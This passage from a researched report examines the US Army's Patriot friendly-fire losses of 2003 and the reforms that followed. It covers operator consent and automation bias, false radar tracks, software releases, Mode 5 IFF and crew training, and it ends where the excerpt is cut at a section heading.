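The Navy's model did not guarantee good decisions either. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner. Hawley and Mares (2007), in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, report that the Navy then spent more than ten years studying how such crews make decisions. It concluded that decision quality depends mainly on situation awareness: perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Hawley and Mares infer that operators with marginal skills cannot achieve this, however sophisticated their equipment. A larger command post staffed by poorly prepared soldiers could therefore have repeated the mistakes made in the vans.

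The 2006 test did not show whether the center met either condition, because the unit was too poorly trained for a fair trial. In September 2007 Hawley still listed the center among the beneficial changes he expected.

The Fire Coordination Center did not replace the vans. In 2019, Drzymala and colleagues described the old arrangement as still in use and noted that the battalion van had limited ability to control the batteries remotely. It is unclear whether the Army formally cancelled the center or kept parts of it in its battalion command posts. A Patriot battalion on Okinawa has since received equipment that lets it move its Information and Coordination Central out of the vehicle, according to US Indo-Pacific Command. This also gives the crew an alternative to the van, but there is no evidence that it grew out of the Fire Coordination Center.

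### The Integrated Battle Command System

The Army's longer-term solution for isolated batteries is the Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS), a command network that connects Patriot to other radars and missile units. In 2005, a Defense Science Board task force instead expected Patriot to turn gradually into the Medium Extended Air Defense System (MEADS), an American and European project, by about 2015. Each MEADS battery would have had three radars with all-round coverage and close connections to other air defence systems, and the task force thought that this should give its crews a high degree of situational awareness. The Pentagon later decided not to field MEADS and planned to end its development in fiscal year 2013, according to the Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E.

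Patriot therefore stayed in service, and Wikipedia's *MIM-104 Patriot* describes the Army's plan to bring it into a broader air defence network through IBCS. Drzymala and colleagues observed three days of operational tests of the integrated system and the debriefings that followed.

The evidence that IBCS developed from the Fire Coordination Center is weak. In 2007 Hawley named the center and "a follow-on AMD [air and missile defence] integrated battle command system" together as new ways to give soldiers effective control. The second was probably the project that became IBCS, but Hawley does not say that it developed from the center.

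The center would have moved the firing decision to a larger team in the battalion's command post, while IBCS is meant mainly to give whoever makes that decision a wider range of sensors and weapons. IBCS still has a crewed post, the Engagement Operations Center, which fits on a truck.

IBCS was in production and in the field by the time of Operation Epic Fury, the American and Israeli campaign against Iran. In *The Solution for Fixing a Command and Control Failure*, Laird argues that the coalition still fought a single battle from several unconnected air pictures, which created the conditions for friendly fire. His opinion article advocates IBCS, but his complaint closely resembles the Defense Science Board's finding about Patriot, AWACS and Aegis two decades earlier.

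A connected network could address the weakness that the F/A-18 case exposed if it includes sensors unaffected by the same interference. It will also give operators more to absorb. Hawley and Mares expected in 2007 that integrated air and missile defence would make operators' work even more demanding. The soldiers Drzymala and colleagues interviewed ranked difficulty understanding and combining critical information as the second most harmful of the eight problems.

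### Whether people can supervise automated fire

Requiring operator consent makes sense only if operators will often stop a mistaken shot when they have the chance. The Defense Science Board's call for a "man-in-the-loop" philosophy and the Army Research Laboratory's first recommendation both relied on this assumption. Hawley, who helped write that recommendation, later became much less confident that people could do what it asked.

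The difficulty with operator consent is what Hawley and Mares call the "Catch-22" of human supervisory control: the operator must spot the errors of a system that was installed because it usually performs better than a person.

Hawley gives two reasons why people are poorly suited to this work. They cannot stay fully alert through long, uneventful periods. They also lose touch with a process they no longer run themselves, so they notice faults later and take longer to regain control. Patriot crews are especially exposed to both problems. Drzymala and colleagues report that operators on deployment typically work for 12 to 24 hours at a time, and that the more experienced soldiers saw a link between fading vigilance and growing reliance on the automation.

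Formal rules have done little to help. Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Pentagon had for about 20 years required "positive human control" of systems such as Patriot without clearly defining it. Officials and developers could claim to have met the requirement by putting "a warm body" at the console. A crew that approves every recommendation would satisfy both that rule and Weapon Safe. Hawley therefore argues that an automated system in the hands of an inadequately trained crew is, in effect, fully automated. Such a crew has no basis for refusing a shot, so asking for its consent delays the launch without adding any judgment.

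Hawley makes a strong case against relying on consent alone, but consent is still useful. With it, even a weak crew can avoid a launch that nobody intended, and Hawley attributes the loss of the F/A-18 to such a launch. Consent offers much less protection when the crew believes what the screen shows and wants to fire.

In 2007 Hawley and Mares held that better design and training could reduce the risks of supervisory control but never eliminate them. Ten years later, Hawley was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for this kind of work, and he thought it was in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. But he also pointed to air traffic control centres, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier decks, where people maintain high performance in complex and unpredictable conditions. Those examples suggest that part of the problem lies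 in how an organization prepares and manages its people. Hawley did not think the Army's Patriot units met the standard of those organizations.

The soldiers in the 2019 study were less worried about automation bias than about an incomplete understanding of how the system works. On a scale where 8 marked the most harmful problem, they gave the two average ratings of 3.0 and 6.9. Most said the Army had stressed the consequences of automation bias in firing decisions so heavily that they would not simply go along with the system. This is some evidence of a change since 2003, when crews learned to trust Patriot without question.

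The study is weak evidence about how crews would behave in combat, though, because it recorded 29 people's opinions, and people who rely too much on a machine may not notice that they do. The warrant officers, the branch's technical specialists, were more concerned about automation bias than the other soldiers. Drzymala and colleagues suspected that greater knowledge of the system made people more aware of the danger, but their groups were too small for a meaningful statistical comparison. They also concluded that automation bias can result from a lack of knowledge. If so, the problem soldiers ranked highest may be a cause of one they ranked near the bottom, which supports Hawley's claim about untrained crews.

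Requiring a person to approve every shot is hardest to justify during a mass missile attack. Hawley, like the Defense Science Board, accepts that defending against such an attack requires a high level of automation. He warns that operators who trust the system too little may restrict it when it needs to operate automatically, just as too much trust may lead them to let it make a fatal mistake.

Bertuccelli's figures for the time needed to verify and identify a track range from ten seconds to a minute. If a dozen missiles arrived together and one crew handled them in turn, the crew would need two minutes at the lowest figure, which is at least half the flight time of an Al Samoud. At the highest figure, most of the missiles would land before the crew reached them. A crew could save time by approving several tracks together, but it would then examine each one less carefully.

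Hawley's answer is "prudent use", in which crews learn from experience when they can trust the automation and when they need to check it. In a war like the one in Iraq, with thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile, this favours requiring consent for each shot. Under a mass attack with few friendly aircraft nearby, it favours letting the system fire. The choice is much harder when missiles and friendly aircraft fill the same sky. In describing Weapon Safe, Hawley does not say who may turn it off, or whether a battery can do so for ballistic missiles alone.

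## Changes to target classification and friend-or-foe identification

By August 2026 the US Army had stopped using Patriot's automatic mode because of past friendly fire, although the system still has it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Army's Patriot Air and Missile Defense System* (2026). Crews now decide whether to fire, but they still rely on the software to classify and identify each track and recommend an action, so the Army also had to improve the information they receive.

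### How classification goes wrong

Patriot's computers classify a track by comparing its calculated height, speed and path with criteria for each kind of object. With broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles, the system identifies almost every real one but also misclassifies aircraft that briefly fly like one. Narrowing the criteria prevents those errors, but the system may then miss an unfamiliar missile, which could destroy the battery's radar.

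The Tornado met broad criteria of this kind. The narrower criteria that the British board wanted, based on Iraq's known weapons, would require good intelligence and a way to revise them for each war. The U.S. Army updates Patriot's databases between major software releases, according to its budget document *Patriot Product Improvement* (2018), but it is unclear whether those databases hold the classification criteria.

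Theodore Postol, an MIT professor who had exposed Patriot's poor record against Scuds in 1991, explains in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft* how two Patriot radars could together create a false track. A radar measures distance by timing the echo of its own pulse. If two similar radars track the same aircraft, a pulse from one can bounce off the aircraft and reach the other, which treats it as its own echo and records a second object in the same direction as the aircraft but farther away.

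In Postol's example, the stray pulse arrives 0.1 milliseconds late. Radio waves travel 30 kilometres in that time, and the radar halves that distance to account for the round trip its own pulses make, so the ghost appears about 15 kilometres beyond the aircraft. At certain aircraft heights and distances between radars, the ghost's height, speed and rate of descent closely match those of a short-range ballistic missile such as the Al Samoud.

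This fits Hawley's account of the F/A-18 loss, which blames radar interference without naming its source. In MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), John Pike, director of the think tank GlobalSecurity.org, gave another reason to suspect interference when he said the Army had never planned to operate so many batteries so close together. Postol suggested that interference contributed to both losses, but it doesn't explain the Tornado loss well, because the aircraft's actual flight path met the criteria for a missile.

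Postol also thought the interceptors' homing was faulty, because they had made large course corrections to reach aircraft far from the supposed targets' expected paths. This agrees with Hawley's description of the F/A-18 case, in which the seeker searched for a missile and found the jet instead. Better classification would reduce launches at false tracks, but it would not stop an interceptor already in flight from diverting to an aircraft.

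### Software releases from PDB-6 to PDB-8.1

The Army improves Patriot through numbered releases of software and related hardware, called Post-Deployment Builds (PDB). DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, wrote in its fiscal year 2004 report, *Phased Array Tracking Radar Interception on Target (PATRIOT)/Medium Extended Air Defense System*, that the Iraq war and earlier operational tests had revealed "significant problems", which the Army was addressing through a development programme already under way. In December 2004, the Army announced software improvements in the identification, classification and correlation of airborne objects. Correlation means recognizing that tracks from different sensors belong to the same object.

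| Release | Main change relevant here | Operational test | Fielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDB-6 | Improvements based on the Iraq war | Mid-2006 to early 2007 | No public date |
| PDB-6.5 | A smaller software update than planned | November 2009 to July 2010 | No public date |
| PDB-7 | New operator consoles and radar hardware | May 2012 to January 2013 | Raytheon began deliveries, probably in 2013 |
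| PDB-8 | Removal of false tracks, better combat identification, full Mode 5 | September 2016 to November 2017 | From 2017 or early 2018 |
| PDB-8.1 | Probably further work on identification and jamming | Planned for March 2022 | No public date |

PDB-6 was the Army's main software answer to the 2003 losses. Raytheon said it included improvements drawn from the Iraq war, according to the defence news site DefenceTalk, but the public record does not list them. DOT&E's *Patriot / Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program* describes the Army's tests of the release with soldiers in 2006 and 2007. The following year's edition shows that the Army had also changed the classification algorithms. DOT&E reported that the Army tried to verify the changes in a December 2007 flight test against two anti-radiation missile targets, but both targets failed shortly after launch.

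As far as outsiders can tell, the next two releases did less to address the faults of 2003. The software changes in PDB-6.5 were less extensive than the Army had expected in 2004, according to DOT&E. PDB-7 replaced the cathode-ray screens with new consoles. Raytheon announced at the Paris Air Show that it had begun delivering the release to Patriot users worldwide, according to Defense Daily's *Raytheon Releases New Patriot System Software*. The US Army first fielded those consoles with PDB-8, according to Shephard Media's *US successfully tests Patriot system*. Some foreign crews may therefore have had better displays than American crews for several years.

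PDB-8 dealt much more directly with the faults of 2003. DOT&E lists false tracks, combat identification and Mode 5 among the things it was meant to improve. In *Patriot force halfway thru major modernization* (Sheftick, 2019), an Army News Service article, Chief Warrant Officer Eric Maule said that before PDB-8, Patriot had difficulty recognizing advanced electronic countermeasures, which could lead it to show false tracks and fire at false targets. He said the new algorithms recognize patterns of electronic attack and remove the false tracks from the operator's screen.

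Maule described deliberate deception by an enemy, whereas the interference of 2 April 2003 was accidental. The new algorithms may still help because, according to Postol, a ghost created by a neighbouring radar resembles one created by a "repeater" jammer. But software trained on an enemy's methods could miss an accidental pattern, and it could also remove a real missile from the screen.

PDB-8 also added non-cooperative target recognition, which gives the crew evidence about an aircraft even when the aircraft does not reply. This matters most in cases like the Tornado's, where a friendly aircraft could not answer. Operators have to request the information, so it helps only a crew that doubts the classification and has time to ask.

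The Army has given conflicting dates for the PDB-8 upgrade. Sheftick reported that two battalions in South Korea began the upgrade in 2017, that nine of 15 battalions had completed it by August 2019 and that the work would continue through 2021. The U.S. Army's budget document *Lower Tier Air and Missile Defense (AMD) System* (2019) lists fielding from early 2018 to late 2025, with an initial capability in mid-2018. The shorter schedule may cover only the rebuilding of each battalion's equipment. On either schedule, some American batteries had the new false-track protection for several years while others did not.

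Less is public about PDB-8.1. The Army's 2018 budget request included money for identification and for protection against jamming, some of which probably went into this release. DOT&E reported that the Army postponed PDB-8's flight test against an anti-radiation missile to a PDB-8.1 test in 2021 because it had no target available, and that the COVID-19 pandemic then delayed the planned start of PDB-8.1's user test from June 2021 to March 2022. A DOT&E list for fiscal year 2024 includes a completed report on the user test.

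Raytheon and its critics disagreed about how much of the fault lay in the software. Raytheon spokesman Guy Shields told MIT Technology Review in 2005 that the main shortfalls, combat identification and situational awareness, "transcend just the Patriot". Raytheon later promoted PDB-8 as building on lessons from more than 190 combat uses and 700 flight tests, according to I-Connect007's *Raytheon's Latest Patriot Takes Out Two Ballistic Missiles during First Flight Test*. Philip Coyle, the former Pentagon testing director, thought software was Patriot's greatest weakness and that Raytheon did not understand it well enough. Postol blamed organizations that did not aim to find and fix problems.

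Raytheon was right that a single contractor could not repair IFF or the data links between services. But Patriot's own software contained the broad missile criteria and accepted the false track. Maule's explanation also implies that Patriot remained prone to some kinds of false track for at least 14 years after the F/A-18 loss, which supports the critics on timing. Hawley wrote in 2017 that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of software upgrades.

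### Mode 4 and why it failed

Mode 4 IFF used an encrypted query and reply whose code changed once a day, according to Aviation Today (2019). A valid reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is only weak evidence that it is hostile, because airliners and friendly jets with broken transponders don't reply either.

The Defense Science Board's published summary does not explain why Mode 4 performed so badly in exercises and in Iraq. The features of Mode 4's successor suggest two weaknesses: replies from aircraft flying close together could overlap and distort each other, and a transponder left in standby did not reply. Mode 4 also worked only if the interrogator and the transponder were both functioning and had the right code.

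The Tornado case shows how long a fault could go unnoticed. The battery's Mode 4 interrogator was working throughout the engagement, and ground crew had checked the aircraft's transponder before engine start. Yet the British board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had responded to any query during the mission. A British Rapier missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft reported no fault. The airmen could follow the procedures for flying home without IFF only if they knew theirs had failed.

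According to the American Forces Press Service, US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder. The British board treated the failure as one of eight contributory factors. The head of RAF Strike Command added two remedies, which the Ministry of Defence was carrying out by May 2004. Every aircraft would exchange an IFF query and reply with a control authority after take-off, and the RAF would modify the Tornado so that any IFF failure triggered a cockpit warning.

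### What Mode 5 changes

The Pentagon told the Navy in June 1995 to lead work on a new IFF signal, according to DOT&E's fiscal year 2005 report, *Mark XIIA Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) Mode 5*, so Mode 5 was not a response to the 2003 losses. The losses did make the need for it much more obvious.

Mode 5 changes its code every few seconds instead of keeping one all day, Defense Daily reported. Each transponder waits a random interval before answering so that replies from neighbouring aircraft do not overlap. Frank Whiston, Raytheon's director of IFF, told Breaking Defense (2020) that Mode 5 also identifies aircraft better at long range. According to Maule, it also gives a Patriot with PDB-8 the aircraft's position, which helps the crew match a reply to the right track.

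The most important addition for Patriot is "lethal interrogation", a last query before a weapon is fired, which a Mode 5 transponder should answer even if the pilot has switched it to standby. It probably would not have saved the Tornado, whose transponder had most likely lost power. The RAF's cockpit warning addressed that fault more directly. Lethal interrogation would not have helped in the F/A-18 case either, because the track was false.

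Mode 5 took a long time to become usable. In 2005 an enemy could imitate its basic reply, and tests produced false targets. DOT&E reported that the Army could not test Mode 5 on Patriot during trials of PDB-6.5 because the Federal Aviation Administration was worried about some of the interrogator's signals. The Army disabled the capability that caused the concern. DOT&E also reported that Mode 5 still produced false targets and swapped the identities of tracks in a Navy test in July 2009. It later passed the Navy's main operational test, according to NAVAIR's *Aircraft identification enters new era*.

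Each service ran its own programme, so the equipment from different programmes had to work together. In June 2013, American and allied forces tested it off the US East Coast for two weeks. The equipment on Army helicopters, F-15s, F-16s and other types worked together, but DOT&E found deficiencies in how Patriot queried aircraft and wrote that both Patriot and Aegis needed to use lethal interrogation more fully. Some command systems could not pass a Mode 5 identification over Link 16, the data link that carries tracks between units.

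The Army was fielding its own Mode 5 interrogator for air defence units by 2014, but full integration with Patriot came with PDB-8. Across the US forces, the Pentagon aimed for an initial capability in 2014 and a full one in fiscal year 2020, according to DOT&E. The National Security Agency, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and NATO required Mode 5 to replace Mode 4 by 30 June 2020.

The F-22 fighter was going to miss the Mode 5 deadline, because the supplier of its transponder planned to release it to the fleet only in 2021. It is unclear whether every other American and allied aircraft met the deadline. Mode 5 equipment can work with Mode 4, which reduces the danger during the changeover, but only if both sides keep the older mode and its codes in use. Mode 5 will never cover civilian aircraft, because it is for military use only.

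### The battalion's satellite link

By December 2004, the Army had added a satellite radio to the battalion's Information and Coordination Central. The radio gave the battalion voice and data contact with the headquarters that held identification and engagement authority. It was meant to improve the battalion's picture of the airspace and its superiors' control. A battalion unsure of a track's identity could ask a headquarters that knew about friendly flights, and receive an order to hold fire.

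The satellite radio in the battalion van connected the battalion to its superiors, but the weakest connection in the Tornado case was the relayed radio between battery and battalion. The satellite radio would have helped the battery crew only if the relay had carried their question and the answer in time. It was more relevant to the F/A-18 case because the battalion van took part in that decision, but someone would still have had to use it to ask whether other sensors had seen a missile.

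PDB-8's communications upgrade later extended the data link between Patriot units beyond line of sight, so that they could move apart without losing contact, according to Sheftick.

### Why small error rates matter

If each of the 60 fire units had observed each of the 41,000 flights once, they would have made about 2.5 million observations, which is consistent with the Defense Science Board's estimate of millions of chances for a mistake. The rates in the following example are invented.

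Suppose that Patriot units make 2 million observations of friendly aircraft during a war, each with a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a wrongful engagement. Even at that low error rate, the expected number of wrongful engagements is two (2,000,000 × 0.000001), and the chance of at least one is about 86 per cent (1 − (1 − 0.000001)^2,000,000).

An independent check that stops nine in ten of these mistakes would reduce the expected number to 0.2 and the chance of at least one to about 18 per cent. Cutting the original system's error rate by nine-tenths would have the same effect, but the Army could hardly confirm that improvement by testing, because errors this rare would almost never appear in a trial.

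Real errors are not independent and tend to come in groups. Batteries run the same software, their crews have had similar training, and interference can affect several radars at once. An aircraft with a dead transponder does not reply to any battery it passes. If mistakes always came in fours, the expected number in the example without the check would still be two, but the chance of having any would drop to about 39 per cent, and any war with a wrongful engagement would have at least four.

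The check also stops fewer mistakes when some of them have a cause that defeats the check too. If half of them do, it stops none of that half and nine in ten of the rest, which leaves an expected 1.1 wrongful engagements and about a 67 per cent chance of at least one. The Tornado's failed transponder was such a cause, because it affected both classification and identification.

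## Crew certification and training after 2003

A Patriot crew can catch the software's mistakes only if it knows enough to doubt what the screen shows. In 2003 the Army's entry standard for crews was Table VIII, the eighth of twelve stages of training and testing called gunnery tables. According to Hawley and Mares, this was the "limited standard" that the Army's board of inquiry objected to. People in the air defence branch told Hawley and Mares that it amounted to a "learners permit".

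### The gunnery tables

Hawley and Mares use the programme of the 5th Battalion, 7th Air Defense Artillery Regiment, to show how the tables work. Soldiers qualify individually in the first four tables and as crews in the rest. The battalion grades the difficulty of its simulated air battles by Reticle Aim Level, with higher numbers for harder battles. Its deadlines run from the day a soldier joins the unit.

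| Block | Tables | Main content | Air battle to pass | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | I–IV | Setting up equipment, learning switches and symbols, fighting a simple battle | Level 5 | 90 days |
| Intermediate | V–VIII | Planning a defence, moving the battery by day, reloading, fighting as a crew | Level 11 | 180 days |
| Advanced | IX–XII | The same kinds of task with harder battles and a move by night | Level 16 | 270 days |

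After Table XII, soldiers keep practising, read manuals and attend tactical seminars for as long as they stay in the unit.

Only two of the seven tasks in Table VIII involve fighting an air battle, one against hostile aircraft and one against ballistic missiles. The other five are choosing a site, packing up the battery, setting it up again, reloading missiles and running a command post. Nothing in the battalion's task list deals specifically with recognizing a friendly aircraft that looks hostile. *Analysis of System Training Impact for Major Defense Acquisition Programs (MDAPs)* (Brooks, Ciavarelli and colleagues, 2012) points out that the Army's separate description of the air battle task does require the leader to prevent friendly casualties. But that description divides the task into ten steps and 109 sub-steps, which encourages trainers to check procedures one at a time.

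The tables predate the 2003 losses. A sample progress form in the battalion's documents is dated October 1994. It shows a sergeant who passed Table IV 67 days after arriving, Table VIII after 159 days and Table XII after 203. The entries may be invented, but they suggest that the Army thought a crew could go from Table VIII to Table XII, the top certificate, in about six weeks.

Hawley and Mares thought the battalion's programme was excellently structured because it moves from simple to complex work and tracks each soldier's progress. But they objected to treating a certified crew as fully qualified. They also worried about the quality of testing, since busy units are tempted to pass crews that have not met the standard. Unit trainers already doubted the lowest certificate, Table IV. New soldiers officially left the Army's school at that level, but the trainers who received them generally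 did not think they had reached it.

### How long it takes to prepare a crew

*Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) gives the fullest comparison of training times. Based on conversations with experts, it estimates that a US officer could become a tactical control officer in about eight months, after four months of Patriot instruction and as little as four months of training in a unit. It estimates that an enlisted soldier could qualify as a tactical control assistant in about nine months. More than half of the soldier's 19-week course dealt with maintenance.

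An Israeli tactical control officer needed at least 31 months to qualify for a crew that answered real alerts. Recruits spent four months in initial training, then four months to a year as junior assistants, who could watch in the van under supervision. Two more months of training made them full assistants. The best sergeants then took seven months of officer and air defence courses and spent a year as junior tactical control officers. They did not serve on crews that answered real alerts until they had completed a final two-month tactics course. Israeli crews also took regular practical examinations, and anyone who failed came off alert duty automatically.

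Hawley and colleagues also compared Patriot crews with American en route air traffic controllers, who likewise watch tracks on a screen and make decisions that lives depend on. A trainee controller spent four months at an academy, with about two instructors per student, and then two to three years as an apprentice. Controllers who moved to another centre had to repeat the apprenticeship, although experienced ones could finish it faster.

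The gap is somewhat smaller than the totals indicate, because the Israeli figure includes a three-month general course for officers and periods of ordinary service in a unit. Without the general course, the Israeli figure is 28 months, still more than three times the American one. The Israelis also spent all of their assistants' and officers' Patriot training on fighting the air battle. Hawley and colleagues did not claim that either organization had found the right length. The length of training became an issue again in 2023, when the US Army trained Ukrainian crews in a shortened course.

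Hawley's team also relied on a rule of thumb from the psychologist Donald Norman, who wrote in 1993 that a novice needs at least 5,000 hours of practice to become an entry-level expert in any complex activity. The team equated this with two years of full-time effort, which would mean about 48 hours a week without a holiday. At 40 hours a week, a soldier who completed the 19-week course and then spent 270 days in a unit would have about 2,300 hours, even if every working hour counted as practice.

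The 5,000-hour threshold has weak support. Norman asserted it for complex activities in general, and Hawley's team did not test it on Patriot crews. Hawley's team also cites researchers who put the figure at 10,000 hours, and concedes that the answer depends on how one defines an expert. The Israeli and air traffic control programmes are about as long as the 5,000-hour rule would predict, but their length shows only how much preparation those organizations require. A shorter, better course might produce equally good operators.

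Brooks and colleagues describe a RAND study, begun in late 1988, that tested nearly all of the Army's enlisted Patriot operators in four simulated air battles. A difference of one category on the Army's aptitude test mattered at least as much as a year of experience. The study also linked training in units to success in the battles. The Army could therefore improve its crews by choosing operators more carefully as well as by training them. The evidence suggests that eight or nine months is too short for such a job, but it does not establish how many months would be enough.

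### Routine and adaptive expertise

The board also complained that crews spent their time on rote drills, which longer training would not have fixed. Hawley and Mares distinguish routine expertise, which lets a crew handle ordinary battles quickly and reliably, from adaptive expertise, which lets it recognize an unusual battle and work out what to do. They call a crew certified at Table VIII a "novice" crew that can cope when things are what they appear to be.

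The distinction rests on the psychologist Gary Klein's theory of how experts decide under time pressure. In his account, they notice cues, recognize a pattern they have met before, recall what worked then and quickly imagine whether it would work now. They rarely list and compare options. This is fast, but it depends on the patterns a person has learned. A crew that has seen only real missiles in its drills will mistake a false track for another missile. A crew with adaptive expertise might notice what does not fit, for example by asking which aircraft had launched an apparent anti-radiation missile when the enemy's air force was not flying.

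Crews build both kinds of expertise through deliberate practice, in which an expert coach watches them work, immediately explains what they did well or badly, and has them try again. Hawley and colleagues found that much of the training in Patriot units was closer to free play, in which soldiers fought a simulated battle without close supervision and received little useful feedback. Soldiers who train this way can repeat a mistake many times and become more confident in it.

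The Defense Science Board had asked for "unbriefed surprises", meaning exercise events that the crew has not been warned about. These are hard to provide. Hawley and Mares estimate that a scenario loses its value after about three uses with the same group, because soldiers recognize it and play to win. If trainers add a Tornado-like track to every exercise, crews will learn to spot that track but may still miss a different fault. Instructors therefore need a large and changing supply of scenarios, and they have to teach crews that the incidents of 2003 were examples of a wider problem.

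Hawley and Mares also recommended adopting crew resource management from aviation, which trains crews to share information, divide up work and back each other up. Airlines treat it as a main defence against human error. They cite an Army study of helicopter crews in which coordination training worked as well as keeping the same people together. Such training would suit Patriot units, where the Army often breaks up crews.

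Brooks and colleagues summarize a less encouraging 1997 study, in which 28 pairs of Patriot tactical control officers and assistants worked through simulated battles, some with conflicting evidence about unknown aircraft. Communication training did not improve their performance. Pairs that had worked together for more hours did better, but only on tasks they routinely trained for. They had no advantage when the evidence conflicted, which is when friendly aircraft are in most danger.

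The experiment suggests that clearer communication is not enough if nobody in the van knows how to weigh the evidence. It tested only communication training, which is one part of crew resource management, so it does not show that the whole method would fail.

### The demonstration course

During the five years after its 2004 briefing, Hawley's team worked with the Air Defense School to show what training for expertise could look like, a project Hawley describes in the Armed Forces Journal. The team had noticed a gap in training between learning the equipment and fighting realistic battles alongside other units. Staff at an Army facility that simulated such battles said crews often needed extensive remedial lessons before they could use the facility.

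One cause was the training software built into Patriot. Brooks and colleagues explain that the Troop Proficiency Trainer, which ran on the crew's own consoles, could not freeze a battle, replay it or give automatic feedback. Instructors therefore could not go back and show a crew where it had gone wrong. The trainer also came with few ready-made scenarios, and a 1988 review had already reported that soldiers memorized where and when the targets would appear.

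The demonstration course used separate training consoles, new lessons and experienced soldiers who taught by deliberate practice. The students came from an operational Patriot unit. The team wanted to show what such training would involve, how well it would work and how soldiers would receive it, and Hawley reports positive results on all three. These results are encouraging, but he gives no scores or number of students, so they do not show how much the students improved. The people who judged the course had also helped to design it.

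Units could now acquire separate consoles to supplement the built-in trainer, but the Army did little to restructure training around deliberate practice, which Hawley's team considered most important. Hawley blames old habits and the Army's preference for technology. Consoles were also easier to adopt, because a unit can install one without changing its schedule, whereas deliberate practice takes many hours from its best operators, who have other duties.

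The Army had missed a similar opportunity before. In the late 1980s, a contractor built an experimental Patriot trainer that showed a student's decisions beside an expert's and explained the difference in text. According to Brooks and colleagues, nobody pursued the idea far enough to give crews more rigorous training.

### Scenarios modelled on 2003

According to Hawley, Army trainers added incidents similar to those of 2003 to their exercises and showed crews how to query the system to confirm or reject its classification of a track. The Army had also accepted that Patriot is not always right, which Hawley thought was perhaps the most important change.

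Teaching crews to question the software is sound in principle. Hawley and colleagues review research that suggests people can manage imperfect automation if they have been told where it tends to fail. The Army therefore has to test Patriot until it knows where the errors occur, and be frank with crews about the results. It had not been frank with them before 2003.

A crew usually sees the software's label for a track first, and may interpret what it learns from a query in the light of that label. Brooks and colleagues describe an experiment from the 1990s in which Patriot operators judged aircraft differently depending on the order in which they received the same conflicting evidence. Instructors therefore have to teach soldiers how to look for evidence against the label.

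It is hard to say how widely this teaching spread. In *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer*, Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings (2017) asked 20 soldiers in one brigade how often their training had required them to analyse information to counter a wrong classification. Six answered "always", eight "often", three "occasionally" and three "never". Most of the group had therefore practised the skill regularly, but three had never done so, more than ten years after the shootdowns. The researchers did not observe the brigade's training, so they could not judge its quality.

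The most demanding exercises took place before a unit went overseas. A team from the 32nd Army Air and Missile Defense Command, which certifies units independently of their own trainers, put crews through three or four simulated battles a day. Each lasted 20 to 45 minutes and ended with a review. Role players acted as higher headquarters, and the scenarios used the terrain, likely threats and rules of engagement of the coming mission. The simulator's operators could also change a battle while it was running. Graves and colleagues watched two of these events and saw the operators introduce new situations in response to what a crew had just said on the radio.

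This comes close to what the Defense Science Board had requested, and it is stronger evidence of reform than a few extra scenarios at the school. But most of the training the researchers saw was procedural. Crews faced only one or two real decisions a day beyond prioritizing tasks. When a crew did badly, the trainers often reran the same battle or a very similar one, and the crew tended to repeat the approved steps until it got them right. Strict rules of engagement left crews even less to decide because they specified exactly what to do or whose permission to seek.

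### The Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer

The Army Research Institute, which studies how soldiers learn, built the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer between 2014 and 2016 to give new crew members more practice making decisions. The course runs on an ordinary computer. Graves and colleagues left out Patriot's switches and classified performance data so that soldiers could concentrate on the battle. They set the course in a fictional war in the south-eastern United States and showed the radar screen as a series of still images.

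The researchers first asked 26 experienced Patriot soldiers and instructors which situations had forced them to think. They drew nine types of situation from the answers, including a misclassified track, friendly and enemy aircraft whose tracks merge, and a fault that leaves the battery damaged but able to fight. The course has one beginner, one intermediate and three advanced modules. At each decision, the soldier chooses or ranks possible actions and marks the facts that mattered most. Those facts are grouped by the headings of a standard Army checklist, which are mission, enemy, terrain, troops and time. In the advanced modules, soldiers wait longer for feedback, and a poor choice leads to disaster before they can reconsider.

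The trainer scores each soldier against the agreed answers of a small panel of experts. It squares the difference between the soldier's rank and the experts' rank for each action, then adds up the results. Any action left unranked by the soldier or the experts counts as fourth in that ranking. If the experts rank action A first, C second and E third out of five, a soldier who chooses A, C and D scores 2, with 1 point each for D and E. A soldier who picks the experts' three actions but swaps the first and third scores 4 + 4 = 8. The worst possible score is 26. The trainer rates the first soldier's answer "similar" to the experts' because it scores only 8 per cent of that maximum. The second soldier's 31 per cent counts as "related", and anything from 50 per cent upwards is "dissimilar". The method penalizes bad priorities more than a wrong third choice, which makes sense when a crew has time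 for only one action.

Twenty soldiers at Fort Bragg, sixteen enlisted fire control operators and four warrant officers, tried the course, which took them a little over two hours. Average scores fell from 76 per cent in the beginner's module to 64 per cent in the intermediate one, and to between 42 and 53 per cent in the advanced ones. Most of the soldiers said they had already received some training in problem solving, but the advanced modules still clearly challenged them.

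It is less certain whether the soldiers learned much. They rated their own skills before and after the course on a scale from 0 to 7, apparently giving both ratings after they finished, and there was no comparison group. The researchers found significant improvement in six of 11 areas, all of which concerned setting priorities and anticipating what the enemy would do next. The average rating for countering a wrong classification, the skill most relevant to 2003, rose from 3.7 to 4.3, which the researchers did not count as significant. They did not test whether anyone performed better at a Patriot console, and they acknowledge that they cannot claim such an improvement. The trial also included no commissioned officers, who usually serve as tactical control officers.

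Some soldiers disputed the experts' answers. Two became visibly frustrated, particularly after giving low priority to a swarm of Harpy drones, which the experts considered far more dangerous. Others pointed out that their battery's own procedures called for a different response. Such disagreement is a weakness in the scoring, since the experts themselves agreed on each case only after long discussion. It could still be useful in a classroom, where an instructor can ask a soldier to defend a choice. The researchers recommended using the course this way, over several sessions.

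By 2017 they had given copies to the Air Defense School, the certification team and the brigade that had taken part. There is no public evidence that the Army made the course compulsory.

### Courses, master gunners and crew posts

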